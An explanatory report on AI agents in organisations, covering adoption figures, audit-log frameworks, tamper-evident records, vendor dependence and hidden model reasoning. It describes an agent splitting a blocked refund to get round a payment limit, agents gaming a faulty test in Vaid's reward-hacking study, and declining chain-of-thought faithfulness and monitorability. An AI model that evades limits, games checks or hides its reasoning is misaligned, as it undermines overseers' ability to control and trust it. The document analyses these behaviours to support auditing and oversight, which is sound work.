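# AI Agents in Organisations: Auditability, Vendor Dependence and the Concentration of Power

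## How organisations run on AI agents, and what the worry is

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and takes actions through software tools, with limited human involvement. It differs from a chatbot, which only responds to messages, and from ordinary automation, in which a programmer sets every step in advance. Most organisations rent the model, and often much of the software around it, from outside companies. This raises the questions of whether the work becomes harder to check and to pass on, and whether the suppliers, or the few people who direct the agents, gain power that nobody can easily take back.

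Suppose an online kitchenware shop uses an AI agent to handle refund requests, a job a clerk used to do. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The agent reads the message, looks up the order and checks the claim against the shop's refund policy. It then refunds the customer, refuses, or passes the case to a member of staff. Finally, it sends a reply and leaves a note on the account.

### The layers of the stack

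The agent runs on several layers, together called the AI stack, and the shop controls only some of them. A common arrangement looks like this:

| Layer | What it does for the refund agent | Who usually controls it | What the shop can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Reads the complaint and picks the next step | The model's developer | What goes in and what comes out, but not the model's parameters and often not all of its working text |
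| Hosting | Runs the model on servers | The developer or a cloud company | Bills, outages, perhaps the region |
| Harness | Gives the model tools, memory and permissions and runs it step by step | An agent-platform company, or the shop's own engineers | Settings, plus whatever logs the platform exposes |
| Tools | Look up orders, issue payments, send e-mail | The shop, its payment company, other suppliers | Nearly everything that reaches its own systems |
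| Stored memory | Keeps notes on customers and earlier cases | Whoever runs the database, often the platform company | Everything if the shop hosts it, otherwise what the platform lets it export |
| Instructions | Set out the refund policy and the tone of replies | The shop, though suppliers may add text of their own | Its own text, rarely the suppliers' |

The shop could take back control of most of these layers. It could download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can run without the developer, and run it on its own servers with its own harness. This requires engineers, and a kitchen shop may not have any.

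The shop is the deployer, the organisation that uses an agent in its own operations. The companies that supply the model and the platform are its vendors. An auditor, from inside or outside the shop, examines the agent's work afterwards. A regulator, such as a consumer-protection authority, sets rules for how shops treat customers and may have legal power to demand records. The customer with the cracked kettle usually doesn't see any of these layers.

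### How widely organisations use agents

Official statistics mostly count firms that use any kind of AI, so they give only an upper limit on the share using agents. About a fifth of firms in the United States use AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, and TechInformed, reporting on a working paper from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, gave just over 21% for the second quarter. Big employers use AI more. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, the share rises from 18% to 32% when firms are weighted by employment. Of the firms that used AI, 66% used it only to help people with existing tasks, without replacing any.

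European figures are higher, partly because they leave out firms with fewer than ten staff. The ONS, the UK's statistics office, found 35% of businesses with ten or more staff using AI in June 2026, up from about 12% in late 2023, though only 10% of those users called their use extensive. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), a separate telephone survey of 3,503 businesses, found that use had doubled in a year from 16% to 32%, as Ingham (2026) reported in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*. In Germany the share rose from 26% to 37%, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). In Finland it rose 17 points to 55%, according to *Tekoälyteknologioita käytti 55 % yrityksistä vuonna 2026* (2026) from Tilastokeskus, the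 national statistics office.

Senior executives report much higher AI use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms were using AI. The ONS attributes such gaps partly to the question asked, because executives report any use in the firm, while lower estimates capture use by particular workers or departments. Nine in ten of the executives reported no effect from AI on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

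The most useful official source on agents covers only the UK financial industry. The Bank of England ran this survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), with the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms behave. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that, of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. But 80% used them to support people's decisions, 46% let them act within predefined rules, and 22% let them act with human approval for certain steps. Only 2% had agents that start and finish actions with little human involvement. The regulators warned that the results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector.

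Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% of those firms expected to let agents make trades, start payments or approve customer outcomes. A refund is both a payment and a customer outcome, so the kitchen shop has already gone further than at least nine in ten of them expect to go, though a mistaken refund on a kettle costs far less than a bank's mistake could. A firm can deploy agents widely and delegate very little to them, and most headline adoption figures don't separate deployment from delegation.

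There is less evidence outside UK finance. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, a law firm's summary of a global survey of financial firms, reports that about 21% had moved past the pilot stage with agents and over half were experimenting.

### Auditing, accountability and handover

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent, evidence-based evaluation of whether something complies with standards set beforehand. An auditor of the shop might check each refusal from March against the refund policy in force that day. A system is auditable if it produces, keeps and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an outsider to check what it did.

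Verma and colleagues distinguish auditability from transparency and explainability, which people often confuse with it. Transparency means that information about a system's design, data and use is available. Explainability means that people can follow how the system arrives at its outputs. The refund agent could do badly on both and still be auditable. If the shop kept each complaint, order record, policy version and decision, an auditor who knew nothing about the computation behind the refusals could show that the agent had refused thirty valid claims. If the shop had deleted its logs, even a hundred pages published by the vendor about its model would be of little help.

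Who does the checking also matters. Internal auditors can see more and get faults fixed early, but Verma and colleagues note that outsiders seldom regard them as independent, partly because their findings are rarely shared outside the organisation. An external auditor is not necessarily independent, because a vendor may decide what the auditor sees or publishes. In the strict sense, an audit is independent when the auditor's access and right to publish do not depend on the vendor's goodwill.

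Accountability requires more than an audit. It means being able to determine whether people kept the rules and who is responsible if they did not. An auditor might prove that the thirty refusals were wrong and then hear three different explanations from three companies, namely that the shop wrote a vague policy, that the platform cut long messages short, and that the model misread the rest. The AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of 30 agent products, describes the same spread of responsibility across the industry.

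Handover means passing a working system to new staff, a new vendor or an outside authority that must run or examine it. It may be needed when a shop changes hands or when the one employee who wrote its agent's instructions leaves. A successor needs some knowledge that an auditor doesn't, such as which odd-looking rules will cause trouble if deleted.

A deployer is locked in when it cannot leave a vendor at an acceptable switching cost. The switching cost is everything the deployer must spend or lose in moving. For the shop, that includes rewriting instructions, rebuilding connections to the payment system, perhaps losing the agent's stored memory, and putting up with some weeks of worse decisions. In the opinion piece *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing*, the consultant Sweeney (2026) compares the buyer's position with that of a major database supplier's customers in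 2011, when the supplier stopped developing software for a server platform that many companies used for their most critical systems. Those customers had contracts but no alternatives. Sweeney advises buyers to insist on clear export formats before signing and to keep permissions, oversight and audit trails in-house. One consultant's advice is weak evidence of how common lock-in is, but it shows what a worried buyer asks for.

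### Secrecy, difficulty and missing records

When somebody complains that an AI system is opaque, they may have any of three situations in mind, and the remedies differ.

A vendor may choose to keep some things secret, such as the instructions it adds to the shop's own or which version of the model answered on a given day. A contract, a law or a competitor with a more open product can change that.

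Another obstacle is technical. Not even the developer can fully explain why a large model's parameters turned this complaint into a refusal. Full disclosure would not solve this, nor would running an open-weight model on the shop's own computers. It is still possible to test the agent from outside, for instance by giving it the same complaint under a different customer name and comparing the results.

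Sometimes the organisation never kept the record, or never wrote down what its staff knew. A court can order a company to hand over a secret record, but not one that does not exist. Verma and colleagues list poor documentation and weak logging among the main organisational obstacles to auditing AI, and report that developers tend to treat documentation as slow and optional. Tilastokeskus found that only 27% of Finnish firms had documented any guidelines or practices for using AI, up 12 percentage points in a year but still about half the share that used AI. The figure was 68% among firms with at least 100 staff and 16% among those with 10 to 19. This is a rough measure, because having guidelines shows how a firm approaches paperwork rather than what it could prove about a past decision.

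Surveys tend not to distinguish between vendors that refuse to explain their systems, vendors that have no explanation to give, and firms that never ask for one. In the Bank of England survey, 34% of respondents named limited transparency into external AI systems as a constraint on buying them. Only 24% claimed a deep understanding of the third-party systems they used, and 81% relied mainly on vendors' safety assurances, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the Financial Times. Any of the three cases could explain these figures.

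### What "concentration of power" can mean

"Concentration of power" covers market share, bargaining power over customers, and control over decisions. Writers easily shift from one meaning to another, but each shift needs an argument.

A platform can have a large market share but little bargaining power. If it serves 70% of online shops but any of them could move to a rival in an afternoon, it could not raise its price much without losing customers. Even a platform with 2% of the market can have a lot of bargaining power if its customers would struggle to leave. If the kitchen shop's memory and connections work nowhere else, the shop will probably pay the price the platform sets at renewal.

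Bargaining power does not necessarily bring control over decisions. A vendor might triple its fee while the shop using its agents still writes its own refund policy. A vendor can also gain control without raising its prices. A model update that makes agents slightly less likely to accept complaints would change outcomes across thousands of shops, perhaps without anyone intending it. Control can also become concentrated within the organisation that deploys the agents. One manager who edits the agents' instructions could determine the outcome of every case that forty clerks once decided using their own judgement, without the vendor gaining any power.

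The UK finance figures show that these things can occur separately. The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the relationships that firms reported, according to DIGIT, and outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. These figures show concentrated supply and growing dependence on it, but they don't measure what the providers can charge. The survey also found that almost every firm still limits what its agents may do alone, which suggests that firms have not handed over control of decisions.

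### The two claims, and the chain between them

One claim is that an organisation's systems become harder to audit and to hand over when it relies on agents that run on outside vendors' models and platforms. The other is that this reliance gives lasting economic or decision-making power to the vendors, or to the few people who direct the agents.

These worries form a causal chain. The refund agent's record is thin, or sits on the platform's servers. The clerks who knew why the policy makes an exception for glassware move to other jobs, and nobody writes the reason down. Changing platform now means rediscovering all of that, so leaving costs more each year. A shop that cannot afford to leave has less reason to look for faults it could not act on, and less bargaining power when the contract comes up for renewal. If a few vendors supply nearly everyone, many shops are in this position at once.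 Whoever sets the model's defaults or writes the instructions then decides a growing share of cases. The most far-reaching version of this argument, called gradual disempowerment, is that people slowly lose influence over institutions as those institutions stop needing their work.

Each step in the argument is conditional, so the whole chain is less likely to hold than any single step. One step can also fail while another holds. Staff at a shop with perfect logs might still forget how its refunds work, and a vendor with perfectly auditable products might still be a monopolist. So evidence for the first claim is not automatically evidence for the second.

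### The opposing view

The case against this worry is that clerks were never very auditable. A clerk left at most a two-line note on the account, and the unwritten reasons were lost when the clerk left. Two clerks could treat the same cracked kettle differently without anyone noticing. An agent works through software, so the harness can record the time, inputs and result of each lookup and payment at very little cost. Its instructions are also written down, unlike a clerk's habits. If the old model version is still available, the shop can run last March's complaints through it again and study what happens.

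AI may also make systems easier to understand and to move. A model can read old, undocumented code, describe what it does, rewrite it for another platform and write tests that compare the two versions. This work accounts for much of the cost of changing suppliers. Instructions in plain English should also be easier to move between vendors than programs in a vendor's own language. On this view, agents lower the cost of switching suppliers, including AI vendors, and dependence will fade as the market matures.

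Both sides can agree that an agent is able to leave a fuller record than a clerk. They disagree about whether it does so in practice, whether the shop or the vendor holds the record, and whether anyone at the shop will still know enough about refunds to understand it.

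## What record an agent must leave before its work can be audited

An agent can log thousands of events and still leave an auditor unable to say whether it broke a rule. The most detailed account of what a log has to contain comes from Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*. They start from the verdict that an audit should produce and work backwards to the evidence it needs. They write the verdict as a tuple, a list in a fixed order:

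V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action under audit, such as one refund, and c is the context in which the agent took it. The finding that the action complied with a stated rule or violated it is ν (nu). The person or component responsible, or the whole chain of them, is r, and σ (sigma) is whatever protects the record against alteration. If the record cannot supply one of these, the verdict is incomplete or there is little reason to trust it.

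### The five dimensions

Each slot needs its own kind of evidence, which gives five dimensions of auditability. Nian and colleagues attach two measures to each.

| Dimension | The auditor's question | First measure | Second measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Action coverage rate: share of relevant actions that appear in the record at all | Record fidelity: average share of the necessary fields that survive, among actions that do appear |
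| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Lifecycle phase coverage: share of a run's phases (attempts, blocks, retries, approvals) that the record shows | Gap burden: total length of the missing phases, in steps or in time |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Structural policy decidability rate: share of the rules that the record can settle | Audit detection latency: time from a violation to the moment the record reveals it |
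| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Attribution completeness: share of actions with a full chain of responsibility | Attribution chain depth: average number of links an auditor can recover |
| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Integrity strength: a level from 0 to 3 | Verification cost: time needed to check the whole record |

Lifecycle coverage is the least obvious of these. Suppose the refund agent tries to refund $620, the harness blocks the payment because it exceeds a limit, and the agent then makes two refunds of $310. A log of successful payments would list only two ordinary refunds, so an auditor needs a record of the blocked attempt to see that the agent got round the limit.

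In this framework, a run is auditable if it meets a threshold on seven of the ten measures. The other three (detection latency, chain depth and verification cost) describe how slow or laborious the audit will be. Each deployer sets its own thresholds, and Nian and colleagues don't suggest values. Two deployers with identical logs could therefore disagree about whether their agents are auditable.

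### Two hundred refunds

Suppose the agent paid 200 refunds in March and the log contains 190 of them. Action coverage is 190/200, or 0.95. Suppose also that reconstructing a refund takes five fields: the order number, the amount, the account that received the money, the time, and the payment company's confirmation. The log has all of these except the confirmation, so fidelity is 4/5, or 0.8. Fidelity is an average over logged refunds only, so the ten missing ones don't lower it. Across all 200 refunds, the shop has 760 of the 1,000 fields it needs.

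Although these scores look respectable, the auditor cannot tell whether the shop followed its rule that refunds over $500 need prior approval. The auditor finds six refunds above that amount. Checking them requires the amount, the approval and the time of the approval, but the log has no approval field, either on the refund entries or anywhere else. The auditor cannot report a violation, because a manager may have approved all six verbally, and cannot report compliance without a record of those approvals. The framework has a third outcome for this, written ⊥, which means that the record is insufficient to decide the question.

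Nian and colleagues state the general result as a proposition. Let F be the set of fields that a rule needs. The rule is decidable only if the records of all the steps that could help to decide it, including any approval steps, together contain every field in F. If one field is missing from all of them, the outcome is ⊥. They rightly call this "not a deep result", but it has awkward consequences. Logging more refunds doesn't help. Restoring the payment confirmation would raise fidelity to a perfect 1.0 but leave the approval rule uncheckable. The same gap makes every other rule that mentions approval uncheckable too, so if four of the shop's ten rules mention it, the shop's decidability rate is at most 0.6. An engineer could have added the field in February in very little time, but no later analysis can supply it for March.

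A rule can count as decidable even when the answer is unreliable. Checking "one refund per order" requires only order numbers, which the log has, but a second refund for the same order might be among the ten missing entries. How much the missing entries matter depends on why they are missing. If the logger drops entries at random, only a small sample is lost, but if it drops them whenever the payment system times out, the lost entries are the ones most likely to contain double payments.

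The scheme covers only structural rules, which a program can check from fields in the record. It does not cover a rule such as "Refund only goods that arrived damaged", because a person has to look at a photograph of the goods to check it.

### From an editable log to a signed one

All of this assumes that nobody has altered the record. Nian and colleagues rank the protection in four levels:

- **Level 0:** anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace, as in a spreadsheet.
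- **Level 1:** the log is append-only. The system refuses to delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography ties them together.
- **Level 2:** each entry carries a hash, a short fingerprint computed from its own contents and the previous entry's hash. Changing a $900 refund to $90 changes its fingerprint, and every later link stops matching.
- **Level 3:** the logger also signs entries, or batches of them, with a cryptographic key, so that an outsider can verify them without relying on the original system.

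Someone who controls an entire hash chain can change an entry and recompute the chain, and if they also hold the signing key, they can sign the new version. So a signed log protects the shop against its platform company only if the platform company doesn't hold the only key, or if the shop has kept earlier copies. Signing a log late doesn't help much either, because someone could have edited the entries before it was signed.

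A chain can also lose its newest entries without any tampering, and it will still verify because the remaining links are intact. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) gives the example of a $450 refund. The control system allows the refund, the agent pays it, and the database then crashes and loses the last few seconds of entries. Nothing in the shortened chain shows that a refund is missing.

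Shaw tested a system designed to prevent this by writing each decision to disk before telling the agent to go ahead. Over 70 runs and 155,946 requests, Shaw crashed, froze, slowed or cut off its components, and found no decision that the system had issued without recording. In five comparison runs, the database confirmed entries before they were safely on disk. Crashes then lost seven decisions that clients had already received, yet every chain still passed verification. Shaw could detect the loss only because the clients had kept their own list of the decisions they received. The kitchen shop would learn that ten refunds are missing from its log in the same way, by comparing the log with its payment company's statement, which shows 200.

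The log also contained 287 decisions that never reached the client and 4,548 that arrived after its deadline, so an entry marked "allowed" doesn't prove that the agent paid anything. An auditor needs a record of the action's result as well as the permission for it.

### How far existing agents meet the standard

Nian and colleagues support their framework with evidence from three of their own tools. One, a scanner that reads agent code without running it, reported 617 security findings in six well-known open-source projects and classed 269 as critical. Nearly two thirds involved tools that accept unchecked input from the model. Nian and colleagues argue that if an agent passes unchecked input to its tools, its log of what those tools did is also suspect.

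This is a fairly loose proxy. A project could have many security holes and an excellent log, or the other way round. The scanner also has a mixed record. *Agent Audit* (2026), the paper that introduced it, reports that the scanner found 40 of 42 known vulnerabilities in a small benchmark, with six false alarms. But when Nian and colleagues ran a later version on OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, it produced 680 raw findings and automatically classed 615 of them as probable false positives. *AgentLens* (2026), which presents a rival tool, objects that a weakness visible in code may be impossible to trigger in a real run, and reports that the scanner found no validated vulnerabilities in Langflow, a tool for building agents. All six projects are open source, and some are research code, so the 617 findings are weak evidence about the commercial platform a shop would rent.

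There is better evidence that a Level 3 record is practical. A second tool, Aegis, sits between the agent and its tools, checks each call against the deployer's rules, and writes a signed, hash-chained record of the call, its result and the decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and at most 23.1 milliseconds in 99% of cases. A model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond, so nobody would notice the delay. Aegis also wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, which at the kitchen shop would mean two or three customers a month waiting for a person to release their refund. The number of deployed agents that keep such a record is unknown, but only two of the approaches Nian and colleagues surveyed offered any protection against tampering.

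They also propose that sellers of agents publish an "Auditability Card" that answers six questions. Five of the questions match the dimensions, and the sixth covers what happens when logs are missing. In their sample card for Aegis, they acknowledge that Aegis has no built-in way to recover when this happens.

### When several agents share the work

Aegis recorded which agent made each call, but not the full chain of agents and people behind it. This hardly matters for a single refund agent. But suppose the shop has one agent summarise complaints, a second decide on them, and a third make payments. A customer writes that the kettle arrived cracked and that a replacement has since come. The first agent leaves the replacement out of its summary, the second approves a refund based on that summary, and the third pays it. The payment log records only the third agent, which followed its instructions,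 although the error was in the first agent's summary.

Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, describe every such delegation as a potential gap in accountability, and point out that a series of properly authorised steps can add up to an outcome that nobody approved. They argue as practitioners and don't measure how often this happens, but the kettle case shows how easily it could. To close the gap, each log entry has to identify the request that caused it, so that an auditor can trace the chain of requests back to a person. If several agents influence one another, the chain becomes a network, and the auditor has to recover the relevant part of it. This is harder when the agents belong to different companies, each of which holds its own part of the log. Whoever runs the software that connects the agents is best placed to keep those parts consistent.

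Even a complete log doesn't make it obvious which agent caused a failure, or at which step. Researchers test how well methods can identify both with a benchmark called Who&When, which *FALAT* (2026) describes as 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, with human labels for the responsible agent and the decisive error. *DeFA* (2026) reports that a simple method, in which a model reads the log step by step, named the right agent in 41% to 47% of failures and the exact step in 22% to 27%. It came within three steps of the error about 60% of the time. Newer methods do better, but *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that every method it compared was much worse at finding the step than the agent, and it notes that longer logs tend to make the cause more ambiguous. A remedy usually depends on finding the step, because knowing that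 a summarising agent was at fault is of limited use if it wrote forty summaries that day.

These methods fail almost completely if the log has lost the agents' names. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) removed the names from the benchmark's transcripts, and accuracy at naming the responsible agent fell from between 35% and 54% to between 0% and 4%. They propose a kind of watermark. Each agent has a secret key that shifts its choice of words too slightly for a reader to notice. An auditor who holds the keys slides a window along the text, scores each stretch against every key, and marks a boundary where the best match changes. In tests with four to six agents, this assigned 82% to 87% of the text to the right author. On the nameless transcripts, it raised accuracy at naming the responsible agent to between 21% and 24%.

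At best, this method solves part of the problem. Heavy rewriting erodes the signal, and the method works only if every agent cooperates. It also requires control over how the model picks each word, which an organisation that rents its model generally lacks. Someone must have set up the keys in advance, and an organisation that plans that far ahead would do better to keep the names in the log.

### What agents saw of one another

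A chain of delegation covers only what agents told one another to do, but agents also read each other's work, which can change what they do. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to report a task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

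When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file showing what teammates had submitted and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When Vaid added a one-line note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, cheating fell from 96% to 68%. In networks of 256 agents, without labels showing whether work had been accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

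An auditor with a perfect log of each agent's own actions might see dozens of agents breaking the same rule, apparently independently. Comparing their code might not reveal the connection, because every agent that cheated in the first experiment wrote original code. To trace the violations to one source, the auditor needs to know what each agent read before it acted. The record must also preserve the labels in the shared file as they stood at that moment. If someone later corrects "accepted" to "rejected", the file no longer shows what the other agents responded to.

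The record should include the agent's instructions, because they can affect whether it cheats. When agents could not see a teammate's work, they cheated in 30 of 68 cases if told that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted, and in 4 of 68 if not told this. The record should also identify the exact model, since behaviour varied widely between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

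Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the rates may not carry over to refunds, though the mechanism plausibly does. If refund agents share case notes and one closes a case without checking the order, the others can read its note marked "resolved".

### Whether agents are easier to audit than people

An agent can leave a fuller log than a person, and that log is more useful if AI reads it. A human auditor might sample twenty of the 200 refunds, whereas an AI model can read all of them overnight. On this view, agents should be far easier to audit than the people they replace.

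This is largely right for structural rules, provided that the deployer has chosen the right fields to log. Once the log has an approval field, a few lines of code can check every refund against the $500 rule without AI. Shops never had such a check on what their clerks agreed to over the telephone. None of the studies here measured clerks' records in the same way, so the size of the agents' advantage is unknown, but it would be surprising if there were none.

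Rules that call for judgement are harder to check. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) tested AI auditors on 900 agent runs. In the usual method, a model rereads the whole log for every rule, so checking 200 cases against 40 rules takes 8,000 readings. The researchers instead had one model summarise each log in a ledger of what the agent did and what resulted, and a second model check each rule using only the ledger. They scored auditors by the chance that a random violation is ranked as more suspicious than a random compliant run, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On rules that combine several facts, a small model reading ledgers scored 0.777, and a model more than twice its size reading the full logs scored 0.713.

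The ledger therefore saves work and improves accuracy, but at 0.777 the auditor still gets more than a fifth of such comparisons wrong. The ledger also brings back the missing-field problem, because its writer doesn't know which rules will come up later, and anything left out can't be recovered from the ledger alone. The shop would have to keep the original logs as well.

Errors at this rate matter because violations are usually rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 refunds are wrong, and that an AI auditor catches 90% of the wrong ones while falsely flagging 5% of the rest. It raises 585 flags, of which 90 are real and 495 are false. These numbers are invented too, and a better auditor would raise fewer false flags, but someone would still have to check the flags after the AI had read every log.

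*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a weak audit score on its own doesn't show whether the record or the auditing method is at fault. Its benchmark therefore poses audit questions at three stages: when only the agent's configuration exists, while the log is growing, and after the run. Knowing which is at fault shows a deployer where to spend money. A better model might judge photographs of kettles more reliably, but it would make no difference to the approval rule, which fails because a field is missing.

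### Volume, cost and privacy

A secure log needs little computing. In *Governed MCP* (2026), adding an entry to a hash chain took 0.73 microseconds. Saving each entry safely to disk before the agent acts takes longer. In Shaw's system, which ran on a single laptop, this step took about 45% of the server's time per decision, and one customer organisation could make about 58 decisions per second. That is some five million a day, far more than a kitchen shop needs, though a large bank might reach the limit. Some designs avoid the delay by writing the log after the agent has its answer, but Shaw cites one gateway for AI models whose first version silently lost audit data in production.

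When the log is unavailable, the system can either refuse to act, in which case a database fault stops all refunds, or carry on and note the gap. The product Shaw tested carries on by default, and a deployer who wants it to refuse has to change the setting.

Privacy is a harder constraint than cost. A record good enough to reconstruct a refund contains names, addresses, payment details and whatever the customer chose to write, which might include an account of a burnt hand. Data-protection law pushes organisations to keep less of this, while auditors want more and some laws require logs. A detailed log is also a target for theft. Nian and colleagues suggest recording only what the rules require and using redaction, encryption and hashed summaries, but admit that they haven't established which of these keeps a record fit for audit. The approval field is easy because it needs only a staff number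 and a time. The material the agent read before deciding is much more sensitive, and Vaid's results suggest that it may be what explains the decision.

### Auditing models from the audited vendor

If an organisation uses AI models to read the logs, the simplest place to get them is the vendor that supplies the agent. The reviewer may then be the same model as the agent, as it was in one of Vaid's experiments, where it checked the agents' code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The shared origin didn't make it lenient, at least when the rule was explicit and the violation was visible in the code. But catching a violation doesn't stop it from spreading if other agents can still read it. Of 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the shared record, 59 went on to cheat, nearly all of them after seeing it marked as rejected.

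The experiment leaves other problems open. If the agent misreads a certain kind of complaint, a reviewer built on the same model may misread it in the same way, and neither will flag it. One update by the vendor could change both at once. The vendor also has a commercial interest in audits that find no problems, and it may control what the reviewer sees of the agent's work, including its hidden reasoning. An audit under those conditions isn't independent, even if the model is accurate.

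Fixed rules in code avoid this dependence but may miss violations that depend on meaning. *PROBE* (2026), which trains a small model to find rule-breaking by agents, gives this warning about four coded checks that it used in place of AI-judged ones. A reviewer model from another developer is probably better for such cases. Nagarajan and colleagues got their results with a 12-billion-parameter reader, and an open-weight model of that size can run on a single well-equipped computer, so even a modest firm could host its own. Before relying on it, the shop could add twenty refunds it knows are wrong to the logs and count how many the reviewer flags.

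## What vendors hide from customers, and what outside tests can detect

The kitchen shop can log every lookup and payment its refund agent makes, because these pass through the shop's own systems, but it cannot log information the vendor does not send. When the agent refuses a claim, the shop may not know what the model wrote before refusing, which model answered, whether that model has changed since last week, what instructions the vendor added, or how the agent did in the vendor's safety tests. An auditor needs none of this to check whether a manager approved a $700 refund, but may need most of it to find out why the agent has started refusing more claims for glassware.

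### Reasoning text

Most current models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before answering. Vendors often withhold this text or replace it with a short summary, but still charge for it by the token (a word or piece of a word). In *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured four OpenAI models and found 25 to 46 hidden tokens for every token of the answer. At the lower ratio, a customer who pays for 5,200 tokens sees 200 of them.

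Without this text, an auditor has only the complaint and the refusal and must guess what went wrong in between. The agent might have mixed up two orders, misread the policy or assumed the customer was lying, and each error needs a different fix.

Vendors have decent reasons for withholding a model's raw reasoning. It is long and full of dead ends, so most customers would get little from it. Sun and colleagues note that rivals could train their own models on it and attackers could study it for ways round the safeguards. Hiding the internal steps also lets a vendor change models, prompts and tools without disturbing customers. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, add that the reasoning sometimes contains dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer.

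The worry about copying is serious, since a rival could gain the benefit of a developer's years of research by paying for some queries. But it justifies only limiting who sees the text, not withholding it from everyone. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has read raw reasoning under terms agreed with developers. Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Opus 4 returned its full reasoning in encrypted form, so a customer could in principle store a copy for an auditor to decrypt later with the vendor's help. The freedom to make unannounced changes is harder to defend, because it directly hinders anyone trying to reconstruct a past decision.

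### Whether stated reasons explain a decision

Losing access to a model's reasoning matters less if the reasoning would not have explained the decision. Researchers call reasoning text faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Davies and Bearman describe three ways it can be unfaithful. The model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification. It may need to write something to reach the answer, even though the words don't describe what it is computing. Or the wording may carry information that an ordinary reader would not notice.

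To catch after-the-fact justification, researchers ask a model the same question twice, once with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. Chen and colleagues (2025), cited in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), found that reasoning models mentioned the hint in only 1% to 20% of cases. The same paper cites Young (2026), who measured faithfulness between 39.7% and 89.9% across 12 open-weight models and found that training methods predicted the score better than model size did. The two studies used different tests, so Young's higher figures don't show progress. The paper also cites a result in which a common training method that rewards a model only for correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points but left accuracy unchanged, so the decline could go unnoticed.

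Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that a customer's postcode did or did not influence a refusal, and then finds no mention of the postcode in the reasoning. If models mention such influences 20% of the time, the omission lowers the probability from 50% to about 44%. If they mention them 1% of the time, the probability barely changes. An explicit mention would be much stronger evidence, since a model is unlikely to give the postcode as a reason if it played no part. Reasoning text can therefore help an auditor find problems, but it is poor evidence that there are none. A better way to rule out the postcode is to vary it in otherwise identical complaints, which doesn't require the reasoning.

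Hidden reasoning may still be better evidence than the explanation a customer gets. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes work by Xiong and colleagues suggesting that internal reasoning may be more faithful than visible output. It also describes an experiment in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without a reasoning stage, though it tested only one kind of hint.

The newest models' reasoning seems to be getting harder to monitor. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" and said the model could do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind said its Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier models, though it still found the reasoning legible and informative. Davies and Bearman, who collected these statements, point out that OpenAI disclosed the problem,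 drew heavy criticism and released the model anyway.

### Turning internal activity into text

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic concludes that if more of the reasoning happens inside the model, monitors have to examine the model's internals as well as what it writes.

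A model represents information internally as long lists of numbers called activations. Earlier tools for studying activations produced output that was itself hard to interpret (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained two models together to describe activations in plain English (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). The first model writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. If the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, the description has kept much of the information in them.

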